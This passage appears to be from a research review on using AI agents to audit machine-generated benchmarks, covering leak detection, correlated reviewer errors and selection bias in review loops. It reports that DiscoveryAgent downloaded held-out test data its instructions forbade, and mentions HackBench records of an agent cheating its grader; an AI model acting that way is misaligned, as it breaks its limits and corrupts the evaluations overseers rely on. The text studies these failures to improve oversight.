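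The claim is still plausible for leaks that are evident from a paper's text, such as a statement that the final model was trained on the validation set. ScholarPeer takes a paper as input, so it would have trouble with a leak visible only in the code. Researchers could test the claim by planting leaks in some papers, then counting how many of those leaks ScholarPeer reports and how often it reports a leak in the unaltered papers.

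### Faults that human reviewers let through

ScienceAgentBench went through several rounds of checks by its creators and nine subject experts before it appeared at ICLR in 2025. BenchGuard later found 12 confirmed defects that remained after these checks and ICLR's peer review.

These results do not show that the models are better reviewers than the nine experts. The list contains only defects that the experts missed, so the experts necessarily score zero out of 12. They may have removed many other defects before publication, and the models did not review that earlier version.

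The BIXBench list has the opposite bias. It comes from the experts' own revisions, so they score 24 out of 24 by construction, while BenchGuard's five models together matched 20. The benchmark had already had an independent human review before publication, which missed faults that the experts later caught.

Two of the BIXBench tasks show how the experts and the models differ:

- One task asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between groups. The reference solution removed two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not mark it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* suggests that the author of the solution knew why the samples had to go, and that this made the omission hard to see.
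- In another task, the experts added a requirement to report the answer as a decimal and not as a percentage. The grader already accepted both, so the change was probably unnecessary. The models' findings matched this revision only partly, which lowered their measured recall.

Peer-reviewed benchmarks can also contain trivial tasks. τ-bench appeared at ICLR in 2025 with airline tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Anyone who ran a null agent could have found this flaw, but peer reviewers seldom run the benchmarks they review.

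Published benchmarks have leaked as well. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study of benchmarks for completing knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). It found that redundant data and test leakage had caused researchers to overestimate accuracy on several widely used benchmarks. They also cite a 2024 study that put solution leakage in SWE-bench at 32.7%, meaning that solvers could read the fix in the material they were given. SWE-bench had passed peer review at ICLR that year. In both cases, other researchers found the leak after publication. People can therefore find leaks when they look for them and have access to the data.

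### How to read the 25.7% figure

Wang and colleagues' automated audit gives the broadest view of what human review lets through. It covered 168 benchmarks, which came from papers accepted for the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track or had been used by developers to present five recent language models. The auditor reported a major issue in 8,819 of the 34,285 tasks (25.7%). The share ranged by subject from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

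The 25.7% figure is the auditor's own count. The previous section's correction for false alarms reduces it to about 19%, with a range of roughly 15% to 21% because the correction is based on a small sample. Also counting partly correct findings would give about 23%.

Even these corrected figures are rough. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the auditor's precision on the less familiar NeurIPS benchmarks is unknown. The calculation also assumes one finding per flagged task, but the average was about 1.6, and a task with two findings is defective if either is right. Defects that the auditor missed would make the true share higher.

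The audit supports the limited conclusion that acceptance at a leading conference doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's individual tasks work. The overall figure is not an error rate for NeurIPS reviewers, because it combines the NeurIPS benchmarks with others, and it is not a leakage rate, because the auditor had no separate category for leaks. Reviewers may well have judged the NeurIPS papers competently, since reviewing a paper doesn't normally involve opening hundreds of tasks. An automated reviewer can do that quickly. BenchGuard's five models went through 50 BIXBench tasks in under 12 minutes.

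### Experts working with an audit agent

A benchmark's developers can use a person and a reviewer agent together. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent helps a person look for errors. The DiscoveryAgent system carries out research projects over many rounds, and a scientist chooses the direction between rounds. After every step, it saves a checkpoint that includes the code, results and reasoning. A separate audit agent can search these checkpoints, answer a scientist's questions and rerun an analysis.

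The researchers had the system write a paper about one of its projects, which predicted the effects of protein mutations. They then changed the paper so that some statements contradicted the code or the records. Eight people had one hour each to find the errors. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| Result | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
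|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement. The direction of the result is convincing, but the ratio depends on a single success in the group without the agent. If that group had found two planted errors, the improvement would have been sevenfold. Only the group with the agent also had the checkpoints, so some of the benefit may have come from these extra records, and the study can't separate their effect from the agent's. The planted errors were contradictions between the paper and the records, which access to the records should reveal.

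The people also corrected the agent. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict it. The agent then withdrew its claim because the two numbers measured different things. A fully automatic loop might have sent the paper back for an unnecessary repair.

In the same project, an audit agent also found a leak that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data from ProteinGym, a public benchmark of protein mutations, although its instructions forbade this. The audit agent traced the predictions DiscoveryAgent was using back to that download and identified the round when the download happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. This single case doesn't show how many such leaks an audit agent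 would miss.

In another experiment in the study, audit agents missed a problem closer to the leaks a benchmark reviewer has to find. The agents checked 50 claims from each of three research systems after the researchers had falsified half of them. The best auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records but 0.268 with only the final report. The falsified version of one report, from an ordinary coding agent, left out a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors that checked this claim missed the change. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments.

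### Comparing people and agents directly

None of these studies gave people and reviewer agents the same machine-proposed benchmarks and counted the leaks or trivial tasks that each found. BIXBench comes closest, since experts and models examined the same 50 tasks. But people wrote that benchmark, and nearly all of the 24 known issues were incomplete instructions.

The indirect evidence supports using an agent alongside human reviewers. Agents have found real defects that experts missed, and the small DiscoveryAgent study suggests that people find more errors when they have an agent and full records. The evidence doesn't show that an agent working alone would find more leaks than a person with the same files and enough time. Most of the human reviewers in these comparisons had less material than the agents or were doing a different job.

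Whether a person or an agent does the review may matter less for triviality. If a null agent passes a task, the result is the same no matter who ran it. Judgment matters more for leaks that depend on what the data mean, such as the monthly salary column or the patients who appear on both sides of a split.

A direct test could combine methods from the studies above. Researchers would plant leaks and trivial tasks in some machine-proposed benchmarks, leave others unaltered, and assign them to a person, an agent, or a person with an agent. All reviewers would have the same files and logs. If one type of reviewer finds 80% of the leaks and another finds 60%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 80 planted leaks per type of reviewer, assuming each leak is an independent trial. With one or two leaks in each ten-task benchmark, that means 40 to 80 benchmarks per type of reviewer,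 plus the unaltered ones for measuring false alarms.

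## When the reviewer shares the proposer's errors or is optimised against

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from reviewers that examined a benchmark or paper once and had no part in writing it. In AutoBenchmark, the proposer and the reviewers are the same model, so they may make the same mistakes, and a reviewer that finds a mistake reasonable won't report it. The loop also submits one version after another to the same reviewers, and each version would give them another chance to miss a defect even if they shared no assumptions with the proposer.

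A reviewer that shares the proposer's errors can miss a flaw in a benchmark even if it reviews that benchmark only once. Selecting proposals that pass review becomes a problem only when repeated, but it affects any reviewer that makes mistakes, including a person.

### One model in every role

Muse Spark 1.1 writes the benchmark, attempts its tasks, marks the answers and acts as all five quality judges. The judges work in separate sessions, but they can still make the same mistake because they are all the same model.

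Yin and colleagues found the same error in three of the graders that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a shop's customer-service tasks. One grader had to identify the office items in an order, but its keyword list left out headphones. Two others, written in separate runs, had the same omission. The three graders rejected all 27 correct answers they received. Another session of the same model, acting as the reviewer, might well have approved the list.

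AutoBenchmark's test of the reference solution has a similar weakness. The proposer writes the solution, the private reference answer and the marking criteria, and Muse Spark marks the result. If the proposer has misread a source, all three can contain the same mistake and the solution will still pass.

A task from Rebuttal Bench shows how much can depend on the proposer's judgment. The solver must decide whether the replies to a peer reviewer of a neuroscience paper resolved three concerns. In the answer key, two are partly resolved and the third is unresolved. The material may include a later message in which the reviewer says they are satisfied, but the instructions forbid the solver to treat this as proof. This rule makes sense if reviewers are sometimes satisfied too easily, but it also puts the proposer's judgment above that of the expert who raised the concerns. If Muse Spark is too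 strict about what counts as a full reply, the answer key, the marking and the reviews may all be too strict, and the low scores will look like evidence that the task is hard.

The construct-validity judge compares the benchmark with a brief and a specification that the proposer writes. Li and colleagues describe Graveyard Bench as a test in which the solver gets a neutral research goal, never the refuted idea, and must propose ten hypotheses without reviving a refuted one. The task about pesticide boxes names the idea and asks whether a trial refutes it, which tests whether the solver can read a trial. If the proposer's specification also replaced proposing hypotheses with reading a trial, a judge could find the task and the specification consistent. However, the task may come from a version that the judges rejected.

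Li and colleagues illustrate the judges' work with three critiques, but they don't compare the verdicts with human ones. The judges' recall and false-alarm rate are therefore unknown.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that Muse Spark may be slightly lenient towards its own work. GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark each scored sections of research papers, some written by people and some by Muse Spark. Both preferred the human sections, but GPT-5.6 did so by a larger margin in three of four comparisons (for example, 1.79 points against 1.35) and by almost the same margin in the fourth. However, the two judges may use the scale differently, and the experiment tested writing, not benchmarks.

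### What held-out solvers can detect

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, describe the kind of bias that held-out solvers can reveal. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of all tasks of a given type. If a test contains only tasks that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, although they are equally able.

A loop that searches for tasks Muse Spark fails could produce a milder version of this bias. If it did, a held-out solver of similar ability would score clearly higher than the solver in the loop. Muse Glimmer is in the loop, and Nemotron, which is the same size, is held out. Nemotron scored lower on all five benchmarks in the earlier table, so there is no sign that the tasks were hard for Glimmer in particular. This is weaker evidence about Muse Spark, because neither held-out solver is a close match for it.

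Testing on held-out solvers can't separate a task that is broken for everyone from a hard one, because every solver loses marks on both. A leak can likewise raise every solver's score.

A good score limits how many tasks can be impossible. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 on the detailed version of Rebuttal Bench. If there had been four tasks on which nobody could earn a mark, it could have scored at most 60, so there were at most three. Nemotron's score of 39.1 alone would have allowed up to six.

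### How repeated review lets defects through

Suppose a reviewer passes a defective benchmark 10% of the time, and the proposer submits ten defective versions. If the outcomes are independent, the reviewer rejects all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, so at least one passes with probability 65%. In general, if each defective version has a chance m of passing, the chance that at least one of n passes is:

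1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Chance that one defective version passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 46% | 99.8% |

The last row uses the share of known BIXBench issues that BenchGuard's best single model missed.

Successive versions of one benchmark are not fully independent. Suppose the reviewer always misses 10% of defects and always catches the rest. If the proposer never changes a defect, it has a 10% chance of passing whether it is submitted once or ten times. The chance that at least one defect passes in ten submissions reaches 65% only if each version has a new, unrelated defect. Real review loops probably fall between these two cases.

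Feedback can make matters worse, because the proposer removes the defects that the reviewer reports and has no reason to remove the others. The surviving defects are then increasingly those the reviewer can't detect. This can happen even if the proposer follows every instruction as intended.

### Why the lowest score favours broken tasks

AutoBenchmark chooses the accepted version with the lowest Muse Spark score. An impossible task lowers the score, so this rule tends to favour broken tasks that the judges missed.

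Suppose the judges have accepted five versions. Four are sound, each with an expected score of 70. The fifth is equally difficult, but two of its ten tasks reject every answer, so its expected score is 56. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the fifth version has the lowest score about 62% of the time, whereas a random choice would select it 20% of the time.

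The rule works against leaks and trivial tasks, because they raise scores. Other selection rules favour other defects. Autodata, described earlier, keeps questions that a large model answers well and a small one doesn't. It will tend to discard impossible questions, but it could favour a question with a hint that only the large model notices.

### Estimating how far reviewers' errors overlap

BenchGuard's results on BIXBench allow a rough estimate of shared error. Its five models missed 13, 15, 12, 11 and 16 of the 24 known issues. If their misses were unrelated, the share of issues that all five missed would be:

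(13 × 15 × 12 × 11 × 16) / 24⁵ = 5.2%

Together, the models would then find 94.8% of the issues, or nearly 23. They actually found 83.3%, or 20. The same assumption also predicts how many issues one, two or more models would find:

| Models that found the issue | Issues expected if misses were unrelated | Issues observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4 |
| One | 5.1 | 5 |
| Two | 8.3 | 4 |
| Three or more | 9.4 | 11 |

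More issues were either missed by all five models or found by at least three than would be expected if the models' misses were unrelated. With unrelated misses, four or more issues would escape all five models only about 3% of the time. Together the five models found 83% of the issues, which is what about three independent reviewers would find if each had the average model's recall of 44%.

Shared assumptions are only one possible cause of the overlap. Some issues may be hard for any reviewer, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* attributes most of the missed issues to conventions of the scientific field. For three of the four, at least one model pointed to the right part of the task without identifying the fault. People wrote BIXBench, so these figures don't show how far a reviewer's errors overlap with those of a machine proposer.

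Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same answer:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, a difference that had looked significant was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for shared errors.

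A stronger reviewer may find more defects in total but share more errors with a strong proposer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

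### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Effect on shared errors | Effect on selection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from another model family | Reduces them | Small if the reviewer stays in the loop | More reviews and more false alarms |
| Executable checks | Large if another model or a person designs them | Large for the faults they cover | Extra runs, and work to write the tests |
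| Hidden review criteria | None | Makes it harder to write for the reviewer | The proposer may not know what to fix |
| Final review outside the loop | Depends on who does it | Large if the proposer gets no second try | A failure may waste the whole run |
| Human sampling | Large | Large if the results stay out of the loop | Expert time |

Models from different developers flag different kinds of problems. In BenchGuard's audit of BIXBench, only GPT-5.4 reported graders that were biased towards one way of solving a task. The two Claude models made 30 of the 36 reports of graders that ignored randomness, and the two Gemini models made none. These reports are unconfirmed, but they suggest that a second Claude model would add less variety than a model from another developer.

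Using different kinds of reviewer has limits, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places. A second vendor's decision model showed a similar pattern. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, unstated conventions, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

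The replacement reviewer also has to be competent. Li and colleagues tested eight models on HackBench, a set of 169 records in which a research agent had cheated its grader. On average, Claude Opus 5 found 72.6% of the cheating commands in each record, while Muse Spark 1.3, a later version of AutoBenchmark's judge, found 38.4%. HackBench doesn't test the review of benchmarks, but AutoBenchmark's judges also have to read records of solvers' work like these.

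Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If five independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound benchmarks, and a benchmark passes only when all five approve it, the loop rejects 41% of sound benchmarks.

Executable checks avoid some shared errors because their results don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Before testing any models, Yin and colleagues screened 267 tasks from existing benchmarks, partly by running the original graders on answers already labelled right or wrong. They removed 45 faulty tasks, including 35 from Terminal-Bench whose grader could count skipped tests as passes. They also weakened individual checks in the remaining graders and confirmed that at least one test answer then got a different result. This shows whether the test answers exercise a check, but not whether the task requires that check.

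A model that writes both a grader and its tests can repeat an assumption in both. In one software task, GPT-6 Astra's grader wrongly forbade changes to certain files, and none of the correct answers used to test it changed those files. More tests of the same kind would also have passed. Someone who writes the tests from the task's instructions, without copying the grader's assumptions, has a better chance of finding the fault.

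Hiding AutoBenchmark's review criteria from the proposer would make it harder to write a specification that sounds valid but isn't, though the proposer could still infer much of the criteria's wording from ten rounds of verdicts. It may be better to publish the general standards and hide the specific probes, such as the alternative correct patch used to test the grader.

Wohnig and colleagues warn that keeping benchmarks private gives their curators control that outsiders can't check. In PeerBench, the evaluation platform they propose, validators publish a hash of each test and its answers in advance. They later reveal a random part so others can check that nothing has changed. A developer could use the same method for hidden review probes.

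AutoBenchmark has held-out solvers but no held-out reviewer, and a final reviewer would fill that gap. In the ten-version example, if one defective version reaches a final reviewer with its own independent 10% chance of missing the defect, the overall risk falls from 65% to 6.5%. This reduction holds only if the proposer doesn't get the result and try again. After ten attempts, the final reviewer would have the same selection problem as the first. Discarding a failed run could waste up to 4,800 hours of work by the two solvers in AutoBenchmark's loop over ten iterations.

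Human checks can measure the errors that reviewers share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find common mistakes. If 5% of the tasks that passed review are defective, a person must check 59 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect. A person can check every task in a ten-task benchmark, although a research task that takes hours to solve may also take hours to check.

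The sample has to include tasks on which the reviewers agreed. When Li and colleagues inserted artificial cheating into records for HackBench, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the results, and people examined the cases where the two models disagreed. Examining disagreements saves time and catches many mistakes that only one model made, but it can't catch a mistake that both made.

### The case for and against AI judging its own benchmarks

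Wohnig and colleagues compare AI evaluation with university entrance tests and bar exams, where candidates don't write or mark their own papers. They argue that benchmark creators may favour particular models, even unintentionally, and that developers can publish only their best results. They mainly criticise how companies and researchers run evaluations, rather than reviewer agents, but their argument also applies to AutoBenchmark, where Muse Spark, a model developed by Meta, writes, takes, marks and reviews the test. Wohnig and colleagues want a network of outside validators, secret questions and supervised runs, and accept that this would take much more work.

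*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* argues for automated review because human authors become attached to their own solution and forget which choices they never wrote down. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution adjusted for patients' sex, but the instructions didn't mention this. As described earlier, BenchGuard cheaply found defects that expert reviewers had missed. The paper proposes using reviewers like BenchGuard as quality gates when benchmarks are built automatically.

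However, the benchmarks in that evidence were human-made, and the reviewers had no part in writing them. The paper's results therefore support using a model to check someone else's work, but they don't show that Muse Spark can reliably check its own. A human author who was the only reviewer of their own benchmark would have much the same weakness. The paper also recommends that a person approve each repair, because a repair can change what a task measures.
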